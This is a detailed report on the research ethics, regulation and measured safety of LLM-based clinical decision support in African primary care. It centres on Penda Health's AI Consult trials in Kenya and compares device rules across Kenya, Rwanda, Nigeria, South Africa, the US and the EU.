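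Older codes treated whole groups of people as vulnerable. CIOMS now considers what in a person's situation puts them at risk, such as depending on the researcher for medical care. The Declaration takes a similar view and adds that leaving people out of research can harm them too. For example, if AI models trained mostly on rich countries' data aren't tested on Kenyan patients, Kenyan clinics will get tools whose errors nobody has measured there.

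Research in poor settings must also respond to local health needs. Testing an AI tool meant for Kenyan clinical officers easily meets this requirement, but testing a chatbot in Nairobi to sell it in California would not. CIOMS also condemns "seeding trials", which companies run to get doctors used to prescribing a new drug rather than to learn about it. An AI pilot could serve the same purpose if its sponsor mainly wanted clinicians to get used to the product.

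Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady, of the US National Institutes of Health, set out a shorter checklist in 2000. The Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026) summarises its requirements as social or scientific value, a valid design, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent and respect for those who enrol. In 2004 the three and Jack Killen added an eighth principle for developing countries, collaborative partnership. Under it, local researchers, officials and communities judge for themselves whether a study is acceptable and addresses their health problems.

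In an interview with the Fogarty International Center, the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes argues that an AI model has to be accurate for the patients in the study. Otherwise, the design may not be valid and the risks may outweigh the benefits. She points out that past vaccines and antibiotics make people in rich countries biologically different from people who never had them. An ethics committee that followed her reasoning would ask for local test results before allowing the tool to be used in consultations, and a silent trial like PATH's in Rwanda could supply them.

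Cluster-randomised trials, which randomise groups rather than individuals, need extra rules. The screening trials in India are an example. When a tool advises clinicians, each group is one clinician's patients, because the clinician may apply what they learn from the tool with one patient to the next. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012) gives 15 recommendations, including how to identify the participants. Nix, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Informed consent in cluster randomised trials*, argue that consent should depend on whom the intervention acts on, whatever unit the researchers randomise. If each patient receives an experimental drug, each patient should normally consent, even if the researchers allocated whole clinics to the drug.

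London, Taljaard and Weijer insist on a strong presumption that researchers must ask individuals for consent. Without it, researchers could randomise groups to avoid asking. They note that obtaining consent can be complicated and expensive, which gives researchers a reason to want a waiver. Williams, in *The 2016 CIOMS guidelines and public-health research ethics*, observes that even the CIOMS guideline on cluster trials is mainly about individual patients and health workers. But an AI tool can also affect a whole health system, for instance if clinicians lose skills because they rely on it, and no patient can consent to that on everyone's behalf.

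### Is the Declaration written for drugs?

Some ethicists think the Declaration neglects AI. Haidar and Shamsi Gooshki (2024), in *Trial-centrism in the Declaration of Helsinki*, object that it centres on clinical trials. They mainly criticise its rules on what participants receive after a trial, which they want to extend to AI tools, especially those built with data from LMICs. They also object that the Declaration emphasises data that could identify a person and so neglects what companies may do with a community's anonymised records. Armitage (2025), in *The Declaration of Helsinki Must Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, also criticises the Declaration's lack of explicit rules on AI and proposes new principles.

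The Declaration applies to medical research on people whether the product is a drug or software, so a trial of an AI tool needs approval and consent like any other. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues go too far when, citing the first of these criticisms, they describe the Declaration as "excluding AI tools".

The Fogarty International Center interviewed ethicists whose views partly answer these critics, though the ethicists were not replying to them. They agreed that AI research should meet the existing standards, though each also thought AI raises special problems. One of them, Henry Silverman, said that AI "is not inventing new issues, it's reinventing old ones". He is probably right about review and consent. The critics have a better case on anonymised data, because a company can profit from a community's records without identifying anyone in them.

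Naming AI in the Declaration of Helsinki would not help patients whose clinic starts using a tool without studying it. The Declaration's one paragraph on unproven treatments outside research allows a doctor to try one on an individual patient when approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. It also forbids using this route to avoid the protections for research participants. This provision suits a last resort for one patient much better than software that runs in every consultation.

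### One tool, two kinds of consent

The Nairobi tool that checks clinicians' notes is AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first version, in 2024, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. The version introduced in January 2025 runs in the background and reviews each part of the record as the clinician completes it. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before going on.

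Researchers studied this version twice in 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the quality improvement study that Penda and OpenAI ran. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a cluster-randomised trial that began enrolment four days after the first study ended.

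| | Quality improvement study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis and reporting | Gates Foundation, with PATH as sponsor |
| Who got the tool | Half the clinicians in each clinic, at random | Half the clinicians, at random |
| Patients' consent | The clinic's general form | Written consent before the consultation, with a mention of AI |
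| Clinicians' consent | Written, for a survey | Written, for taking part |
| Encouragement to follow the advice | Coaching, recognition and rankings | None added for the trial |
| Safety monitoring | Penda's own reporting process | Independent board, as well as staff outside Penda |

The same Kenyan ethics committee, which belongs to the health charity Amref Health Africa, approved both studies. For the quality improvement study, it required nothing beyond the form Penda already used, which covered follow-up phone calls and research on patients' data without identifiers. The committee reasoned that the research did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout, and that Penda collected all the data routinely and the researchers analysed it without identifiers. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended.

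In the trial, research assistants explained the study and obtained written consent before each patient saw a clinician. Parents or guardians consented for children, and children aged 12 or over also agreed themselves. The assistants told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (about 3%) declined.

The committee's two decisions are consistent if consent is needed mainly for contacting patients and using their data. The trial's staff phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, which is not part of ordinary care, whereas the quality improvement study relied on calls that Penda already made. But a patient whose clinician had the tool faced about the same chance of bad advice in both studies.

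Both studies had a Kenyan national research licence and county approval, and the health ministry and the national digital health agency also approved the quality improvement study. The two papers list only Kenyan approvals, although OpenAI and PATH are American. If no American committee reviewed either study, the studies fell short of the Declaration's rule on approval in both countries. It's debatable how much patients lost by this, since a Kenyan committee knows more about Kenyan clinics, and critics of offshored trials have often complained that outsiders made the decisions.

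### Was the tool routine care?

The committee's first reason matters most, because the other two concern only the data. Patients would plausibly have encountered the tool anyway. Penda had used software to guide its clinicians since 2019, and they were already using the first version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues describe the rollout as Penda's own decision and the research as a study of that rollout. Clinics often introduce new software to some staff first, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them.

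But the way Penda introduced the tool looks more like an experiment than a normal rollout. Penda split the clinicians at random within each clinic, which matters little to patients but a lot for measuring the tool's effect. The committee's approval number dates from 2024, so the partners had planned the study before the rollout started. They wanted to show other health systems how to adopt such tools, which is generalisable knowledge by the CIOMS definition. The committee evidently agreed that this was research, since it reviewed the study, but it treated the allocation as ordinary care and only the analysis as research.

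That division fails for patients in the comparison group. The software also ran during their visits, in what Penda called shadow mode. It sent their notes to the model and stored the replies, including red alerts, without showing them to the clinician. Penda did this to compare the two groups, and the hidden replies could not have helped the patient in the room. Withholding the alerts was defensible because nobody yet knew whether they improved care, but no patient would have gone through this as part of routine care.

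The general form did not let patients choose whether to be exposed to the tool either. Of the 52,409 visits that met the study's criteria, 11,664 were by patients who had not agreed to the form. The researchers left those visits out of their analysis, but the patients still saw clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

One way to test the committee's reasoning is to ask what Penda would have done if the committee had said no. It would probably have introduced the tool anyway, perhaps to everyone at once. If so, the study created no extra risk for patients in the AI group and changed care only for the comparison group, by delaying the tool. The committee was then roughly right about the risk from bad advice. But if Penda would have waited, or started with a few enthusiastic clinicians, many patients encountered the tool only because of the study. The published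 account does not show which is true, but a committee could find out by asking the clinic for the rollout plan it had before the researchers got involved.

The rule from Nix and colleagues suggests that the clinicians' consent was missing too. AI Consult acts partly on clinicians, by reading their work and interrupting them. If it resembles a training course, the clinicians are the main research participants and the patients are affected only indirectly. It seems closer to a diagnostic test, which would make the patients participants as well, because the model comments on one person's symptoms and treatment. Either way, the clinicians' consent matters. Korom and colleagues report asking for it in writing only for the survey, because surveys were not part of normal work. In the trial, clinicians had to agree in writing to take part, and the researchers excluded 570 patients whose clinicians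 had not.

### Light review or full consent?

The first argument for light review is that the risk is low. Before the study, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because one case had too little documentation to assess, and finding no unsafe replies among the other 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At Penda's 1,000 visits a day, that could mean about 30 unsafe replies daily. The audit also covered the version that clinicians had to ask for advice, not the one that interrupts them. In the later trial, a panel of Kenyan doctors judged 42 of 1,000 replies behind red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool.

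Supporters of light review also stress that the clinician makes every decision. This is a safeguard, but Penda weakened it during the quality improvement study by tracking how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, telling clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues and sending coaches to those who needed help. Penda had reviewed the alerts, found most of them good and reasonably worried that clinicians were ignoring useful warnings. But a junior clinician is less free to overrule the software when a manager is counting unresolved alerts, so a committee should give that freedom little weight when it assesses the risk. In the trial, which had the stricter consent rules, clinicians were under less pressure to follow the AI.

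Requiring individual consent also slows research and limits what it can find. The quality improvement study analysed 39,849 visits, while the trial enrolled 9,702 in about the same number of weeks, partly because staff had to recruit and follow up each patient. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, which would be very hard with individual written consent. Their trial also left out emergencies and adults who could not consent, so it provides little evidence about the tool's effect on some of the sickest patients. Slow review is a particular problem for AI because developers may have replaced the model by the time a study ends. Models more capable than GPT-4o came out too late for Penda to use in its study.

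The best argument for light review is that strict rules for studies could leave more patients exposed to untested tools. If a clinic needs written consent to give a tool to half its clinicians at random, but none to give it to all of them, the easy choice is to give it to everyone and measure nothing. Horizon 1000 could face this choice in each of its 1,000 clinics. Doctors have had a similar complaint for decades, that they need permission to test a treatment on half their patients but not to give it to all of them.

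The incentive argument is a reason to make evaluation easier, but not a reason to tell patients nothing. The trial undermines any claim that consent was impracticable, since researchers obtained it in the same clinics within days of the first study, and almost everyone agreed. Patients who sign a general form in advance also cannot learn from it who is paying for a particular study. Here the funder was the company that supplies the model, which is the kind of interest that CIOMS wants researchers to disclose.

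Vina Vaswani, another of the ethicists the Fogarty International Center interviewed, doubts whether patients can give informed consent to a system whose workings even doctors cannot explain. But few patients know how their antibiotics work, yet they can still consent to them. Patients need to know a few fairly simple things about AI Consult: it is new, it can be wrong, the clinician can ignore it, and an outside company's model reads the notes.

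Penda could have informed patients through a notice at reception and a sentence from the nurse. Patients who objected could have seen a clinician without the tool, since Penda had left half the clinicians in every clinic without it, though staff would also have had to switch off shadow mode for those visits. A few such choices would have had little effect on the study. CIOMS asks committees to consider this kind of simpler consent before they waive consent, and it would have allowed a large study without treating the random allocation of an unproven tool as routine care.

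The committee's judgement of the risk mattered more than usual in Kenya because the country's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. A committee can reasonably ask for less when a regulator has already checked the product.

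## Which regulators have power over these tools, and is oversight really weaker?

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medicines and medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Agweyu and colleagues therefore did not apply for the Kenyan equivalent of an investigational device exemption, which American sponsors need before they test certain uncleared devices on patients. The trial's other Kenyan approvals covered only a study, so the ethics committee's authority over the software ended with the research. A device regulator can demand evidence, inspect updates and order a recall for as long as clinics use a product.

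The trial report does not give the board's reasons. The board may have had few rules to apply, since The Star (2026) reports that Kenya's device rules used to cover software only in broad terms. Or it may have seen the tool as advice that a clinician is free to ignore, which is roughly how American law treats such software. If the board lacked rules, Kenya's oversight was weaker than that of richer countries, but if it followed the American approach, the United States, where OpenAI is based, has the same gap in oversight.

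### How software becomes a medical device

Medical device regulation determines whether a product, including software, needs official clearance before use on patients. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa all draw on definitions from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Under these definitions, software can be a medical device in its own right if it serves a medical purpose without being part of a machine.

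Regulators start with the software's intended use, which they judge from the maker's specifications, instructions and other information, according to *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024), from the country's food and drug agency, NAFDAC. The same AI model can therefore be part of a medical device in one product and not in another. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, but Penda's standing instructions gave it a clinical role. If AI Consult were a device, its manufacturer would probably be Penda or EasyClinic, the company behind Penda's record system. OpenAI could remain outside the regulatory process, even though it controls the model.

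The regulator then assigns a risk class. Nigeria and Rwanda use the same grid, in which category IV carries the highest risk:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

AI Consult comments on everything from skin complaints to possible pneumonia. Software with several uses goes into the highest category that applies, so AI Consult would fall in the row for critical conditions. It can propose a different diagnosis and make the clinician acknowledge a red pop-up, which seems closer to driving the next step than to informing it. That would put it in category III, though Penda could argue that the tool only informs clinicians and belongs in category II.

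Nigeria requires three kinds of evidence. The developer must show that the medical link is real, for example that fast breathing can mean pneumonia in a small child like the feverish two-year-old at the start of this report. It must also show that the software processes its inputs accurately and reliably, and that it achieves its purpose in ordinary care for the patients it is meant for. Reliability is unusually hard to show for an LLM, because a clinician can type anything into the note and the model can write almost anything back, so no test set covers all the possibilities.

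The regulator issues a certificate if the evidence satisfies it. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) provide for two assessors, a review committee and a decision within nine months. Nigeria allows 120 working days, or nearly six months, and pauses the count when it raises queries. Certificates in both countries last five years, which is a long time for an LLM. In Rwanda, a developer that upgrades its software or changes the algorithm must apply to vary the registration, and the regulator may reassess the product, depending on the change. A company that builds on somebody else's model may have to apply whenever the supplier retires a version.

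After clearance, makers must report incidents and watch for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or records change. In Kenya they would also send the regulator annual updates, according to *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026).

### New rules in Africa

Kenya's position has changed since the trial. In April 2026 The Star reported that the board had published a guideline on medical device software. Ouma called it a draft that same month, and three weeks later Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, wrote that the board was still drafting the rules. The board may have released the text for comment, so it is unclear whether developers already have to comply. Ngugi writes that the rules would cover symptom checkers and AI that helps clinicians make decisions, which would include tools like AI Consult. Most exercise, sleep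 and diet apps would not be covered.

Kenya's data requirements could be hard for any LLM tool to meet. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on devices, told The Star that AI tools need training on Kenyan data, and that developers must show that the data they collect stays in Kenya and isn't shared with third parties. AI Consult removes patients' names and other identifiers, but it still sends the rest of the note to an American company's model. If the board applies these requirements literally, developers will have to run downloadable models on Kenyan servers and train them further on local records. The requirements will change little if the board exempts anonymised notes.

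Rwanda's guideline took effect on 11 December 2025. It covers all standalone software that meets the definition of a medical device and sets extra requirements for AI on bias, transparency and drift. Anyone who wants to run a clinical trial of such software must submit an ethics certificate, proof of registration in a public trial registry and proof of local insurance for the participants.

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000 the following month, so stricter rules on paper did not deter them. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that they chose Rwanda for its lax regulation, because they had presumably planned the programme well before, and because the rules matter only if Rwanda FDA applies them to the pilots. Calling the work a pilot rather than a trial could still affect how the rules apply, as it did with the HPV vaccine project in India.

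The guideline also looks unfinished. The first version has a placeholder instead of a document number. Its definition of a product under investigation is mostly about drugs and placebos, and its section on trial applications mentions bioavailability studies, which measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. Rwanda FDA evidently adapted the guideline from its paperwork for medicines. That does not make the rules invalid, but the first staff to assess an LLM will have to improvise.

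Nigeria has banned the use of unregistered medical devices. Its software guideline has applied since July 2024 but contains nothing specific to AI. Ghana FDA's *Guideline for Registration of Software as Medical Device* dates from 2017.

South Africa has the widest gap between its rules and its practice. Its regulator, SAHPRA, states in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that every AI device needs authorisation, and gives clinical decision support as an example. Yet as of September 2025 it had not begun to register individual devices of any kind. Instead, companies obtained a licence to import or make devices and listed their products. For the two higher risk classes, SAHPRA also wanted proof of approval from one of six foreign regulators, including those of the US and the EU, or from the World Health Organization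 (WHO).

Regulatory reliance, in which one regulator bases its decision on another's assessment, is a problem for LLM tools that American law exempts, because their makers have no American approval to show. Kenya could run into this problem too, since Muchangi (2025) reports that it has agreed to rely on American authorisation for some medical products by December 2026.

The WHO rates national regulators on a four-level scale, where level 3 means a stable and well-functioning system. By the end of 2024, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Rwanda had reached level 3, but Kenya had not. These ratings are for medicines and vaccines, so they are poor evidence of whether a regulator can assess software. Wairimu says the Kenyan board has the capacity to check software and has hired new experts, but also that it is still recruiting people with technical skills.

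### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more staff and experience than any of these agencies, but Congress has limited its power over clinical decision support. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some of this software out of the definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

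- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, about the patient or in general.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

AI Consult would plausibly meet the conditions on images, information and users. It reads notes instead of scans, and the FDA does not generally count routine vital signs from a single visit as a pattern. Its users are registered clinicians.

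The condition on independent review is the hardest. If a tool warns that 48 breaths a minute is fast for a two-year-old, a clinician can quickly check that against a guideline. But an LLM's explanation of its advice is also generated text, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at the advice. AI Consult probably passes if "the basis" means medical reasons that a clinician can verify, but hardly any LLM would pass if it means the process inside the software. The legal test also depends on what the maker intends, so a tool could qualify even if tired clinicians accept whatever it suggests.

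If AI Consult qualifies, an American clinic could have introduced it without FDA clearance, just as Penda introduced it in Kenya without clearance from the board. So a sponsor would not have to leave the US to avoid device regulation for this kind of tool. Other reasons, such as need, cost and the host government's invitation, would explain more of the decision to start abroad.

The FDA loosened its rules in January 2026. It had previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Now it will generally not enforce device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the old policy imposed conditions with no basis in the statute (Covington, 2026).

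In the same week, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). FDA had taken that guidance from the international regulators' forum. Rwanda's new guideline, adopted less than a month before the withdrawal, requires developers to follow the forum's version.

The American exemption does not cover software that reads medical images, which is still a device even if the image is an ordinary photograph that somebody later analyses for a medical purpose. The tuberculosis software that reads X-rays in Chad would therefore need clearance in the US. The exemption also excludes tools for patients, because the user must be a health professional. FDA's definition requires a licence, registration or certificate from a governing body, which many community health workers may lack. So American law is strictest about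 software that works without a clinician who could catch its mistakes. Places without doctors need those tools most, and a company that wanted to avoid FDA would have the strongest reason to take them abroad.

### Europe's slower timetable

The European Union has no comparable exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. AI Consult would almost certainly need this assessment.

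The European rules still allow ambitious products. The British company Flok Health had to satisfy an assessor before its physiotherapy service obtained class IIa approval in 2025. The service's AI may now assess, diagnose, treat and discharge patients without human supervision, according to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025).

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, but lawmakers have postponed them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary. The changes were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Medical device rules still apply in the meantime. Even so, on paper, Rwanda's requirements written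 specifically for medical AI are now in force, while the EU's main ones are more than a year and a half away.

For an LLM that advises clinicians, the rules compare as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Does the tool need clearance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Not in 2025; probably yes under the 2026 guideline | Unclear whether the guideline is in force |
| Rwanda | Yes on paper, if it meets the device definition | New rules, partly adapted from those for drugs |
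| Nigeria | Yes on paper, if it meets the device definition | Nothing specific to AI |
| South Africa | Yes on paper | No registration of individual devices as of September 2025 |
| United States | Probably not, if clinicians can check the advice | Depends on what the maker intends |
| European Union | Normally yes | AI Act duties for devices postponed to 2028 |

On written law alone, the US is the most permissive of the six for this kind of tool.

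### Did consumer chatbots skip the strict countries?

Consumer products offer a more direct test, because a company can choose which markets to open. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. According to the help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company opened the waiting list to users in every country it serves outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that regulations in those places require extra compliance measures, so their exclusion is what critics would predict.

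But the full launch, on 23 July 2026, was for American users. The feature remained blocked in the same European countries, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* (2026), and the link to medical records worked only in the US. OpenAI avoided the strictest jurisdictions, but it launched first in its home market, where it has customers, electronic records to connect to and relatively loose privacy law, rather than in the poorest countries. Notebookcheck attributes the European exclusion to rules on health data, not on medical devices, and Germans could still put health questions to the ordinary chatbot. This is one product from one company, so it cannot show how the whole industry behaves.

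Ordinary chatbots mostly escape device regulation because of how their makers describe them. At launch, OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Where intended use decides what counts as a device, such a statement does much to keep a product outside device regulation. People ask ChatGPT about 300 million health questions a week, up from 230 million in January, according to Notebookcheck, and some of them are surely seeking a diagnosis.

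In January, US FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit its regulation of wearable devices and software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*. Ngugi presents Kenya's plans as a response to the growing number of people who turn to chatbots for medical advice. The plans include symptom checkers, but it is unclear whether the rules would cover a general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. The free health advisor that Gates wants for people in Africa would be easier to regulate because its whole purpose would be medical, and its maker could not plausibly deny that.

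### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

Liability law can make companies careful even where regulators are weak, if patients can sue somebody. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for managing their patients. This protects patients in one way, since clinicians cannot blame the computer, but it also puts the legal risk on clinical officers who did not choose the software and cannot inspect it.

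Other parties contribute to a bad suggestion too. EasyClinic built the record system, Penda wrote the model's instructions, and OpenAI supplied the model under its own terms. Each could blame another. The software's records would help settle who was responsible, because they show what the model advised and what the clinician did next. But the clinic and its suppliers hold those records, and a patient who never learns that an AI was involved has no reason to ask for them.

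Patients in rich countries face some of the same obstacles. The day before ChatGPT Health launched in the US, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him not to see a doctor and that he nearly died as a result. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, under which the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The pastor can sue in an American court near home, but a Kenyan with the same complaint would face the same terms and might also have to sue a foreign company abroad, as the families in Kano did.

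Device rules do little to fill this gap. Nigeria's registration form makes the applicant promise to indemnify the regulator against claims, but contains no such promise to patients. Rwanda's insurance requirement protects only patients in clinical trials, which is another reason it matters whether officials classify a pilot as a trial. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive covers products sold in the EU, so it will not help a patient in Nairobi.

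### Where oversight is thin

"Weakest" is a poor description of the written rules in the African countries where sponsors are introducing LLM tools for clinicians, but a better description of enforcement. Rwanda FDA's procedures call for inspecting a developer's software operation, unless the agency relies on a certificate that another regulator has recognised. Its inspectors seem unlikely to gain much access to OpenAI. The agency would also be judging a $50 million programme that Rwanda's health ministry has welcomed, and blocking it would be politically damaging. The US FDA also faces political pressure, but no single company's programme makes up a comparable share of American health spending.

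The gap in oversight is widest for software that works without a clinician, such as image readers and advice apps for patients. American and European regulators review image readers before sale, but South Africa, which has one of Africa's better established regulators, was still only listing them in 2025. Patients in poorer countries are also less likely to be compensated for a mistake, or to see a second clinician who might notice it.

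Regulators everywhere have little oversight of general chatbots or of the models underneath medical tools, which suppliers can replace faster than any regulator can review them. Incident reporting also misses some errors, and more money would not fix this. If a nurse accepts a wrong suggestion, the record shows the diagnosis and prescription as the nurse's own. Unless somebody compares the software's advice with the patient's outcome, the error looks like an ordinary human one and nobody reports it to the device regulator.

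## What did the studies of AI Consult in Kenya find?

Clinicians at Penda Health began using AI Consult on patients in February 2024, about a year before doctors outside the company began rating its advice. Studies since then show fairly clearly that the tool improves what clinicians write in the record. Nobody yet knows whether it makes patients healthier, because the one randomised trial was too small to confirm the modest benefit its results suggest.

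### How the tool works

The current version of AI Consult sends the note to OpenAI's model whenever the clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The instructions Penda sends with it describe the clinics and the diseases common in Kenya, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of problems that should get a green, yellow or red response. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

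Kim describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a sign of a congenital heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

Penda found it hard to decide which missing information should trigger an interruption. It made missing vital signs a red alert. Incomplete histories also triggered red alerts at first, but this happened so often that Penda relaxed the rule. Even then, Korom and colleagues report that about 40% of visits with clinicians who could not see the alerts ended with an unresolved red alert.

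### The clean audit

Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice and choose a kind of feedback, such as a short summary or a full consultation of several paragraphs. Penda's technology team tested it on sample cases before the launch. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% within eight months after the launch. By the start of October 2024, clinicians had used it in 56,050 visits.

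In its early audit of 100 cases, Penda's quality team found no unsafe advice. It scored replies from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of the 99 replies it could assess, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. Korom and colleagues write that this audit, and the fact that clinicians make the final decisions, gave Penda's leaders the confidence to try the tool more broadly.

### What a larger panel found

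A later review of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was much less reassuring. A panel of Kenyan doctors read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 of the model's replies (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations. They classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (54 replies) and failure to mention a serious diagnosis the clinician should have considered (37 replies).

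Penda advertised for these doctors on 30 January 2025, the day it switched on version 2 for half of its clinicians. The outside check on version 1 therefore began only when version 2 was already being used in patient care.

One group of reviewers found no harmful replies among 99, while the other found 115 among 1,469, or 7.8%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the probability of finding none among 99 would be about one in 3,000 (0.922^99). Either the two groups used different thresholds for "harmful", or they were reading different kinds of reply.

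Both are probably true. The written definitions look similar, since Penda's lowest score covered unnecessary tests and inappropriate diagnoses as well as bad treatment. But the panel also counted omissions, and Penda's team could have given a reply with a minor fault a neutral 3. If only the 37 major concerns count, the rate falls to 2.5%, and the probability of finding none in 99 rises to about 8%. The researchers also rechecked the major cases and concluded that many were judgement calls. In most of them the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37.

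The replies differed too. The panel read only answers to the most detailed of the four prompts. By September, clinicians chose that prompt in fewer than 9% of AI-assisted visits. Longer answers leave more room for mistakes, and clinicians may have saved this prompt for hard cases. The audit may also have covered an older model, because Obong'o and colleagues describe the early tool as running on GPT-4, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, three months after the launch.

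Penda's quality team, which ran the audit, helped to develop AI Consult. The panel was more independent, but Penda's human resources department recruited its doctors, and four of the study's authors, two of them from Penda, set the reference answers that the doctors had to roughly match before rating real cases. Most records were read by only one doctor each.

The true rate of dangerous advice was probably below 7.8% and almost certainly above zero. The tool's developers audited 100 cases, which was a reasonable first step but a weak basis for extending the tool to half the clinicians in the network.

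The clinicians' own notes were much worse than the model's replies. The panel had safety concerns about the first version of 547 notes (37%), and judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 137 of them. After reading the model's reply, clinicians removed all or part of the risk in 118 cases. This is a strong argument for the tool, since a clinic that rejects it would still make the errors it makes now.

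Agweyu and colleagues were concerned that clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but only 22% of the helpful ones. The contrast may be less alarming than it looks, because if the model endorsed a mistake already in the note, a clinician who changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful advice. The failure to use helpful advice is easier to interpret. In 362 visits, clinicians left a risky plan in place although the model had offered helpful guidance.

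Two other findings are only weak evidence of safety. Follow-up identified no patient injured by the harmful advice, but Penda's quality team did the checking, using the clinics' own records and incident reports. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the replies they rated in 2024, but if even a few per cent of replies were unsafe, these ratings were a poor way to detect them.

### The study with OpenAI

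The quality improvement study in early 2025 compared 57 clinicians who had version 2 with 49 who did not. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover March and April, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the software:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
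|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Care at Penda may be that poor, or the raters may have been strict. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. Such disagreement would not favour either group, so it doesn't account for the improvement, but it makes the study's projection of 29,000 fewer treatment errors a year at Penda very uncertain.

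A more serious limitation is that the raters judged only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. If two clinicians both told a mother when to bring her child back but only one recorded it, the raters would mark the other down for missing advice. Some of the improvement is therefore probably better record-keeping rather than better treatment, though better notes do help the next clinician who sees the child.

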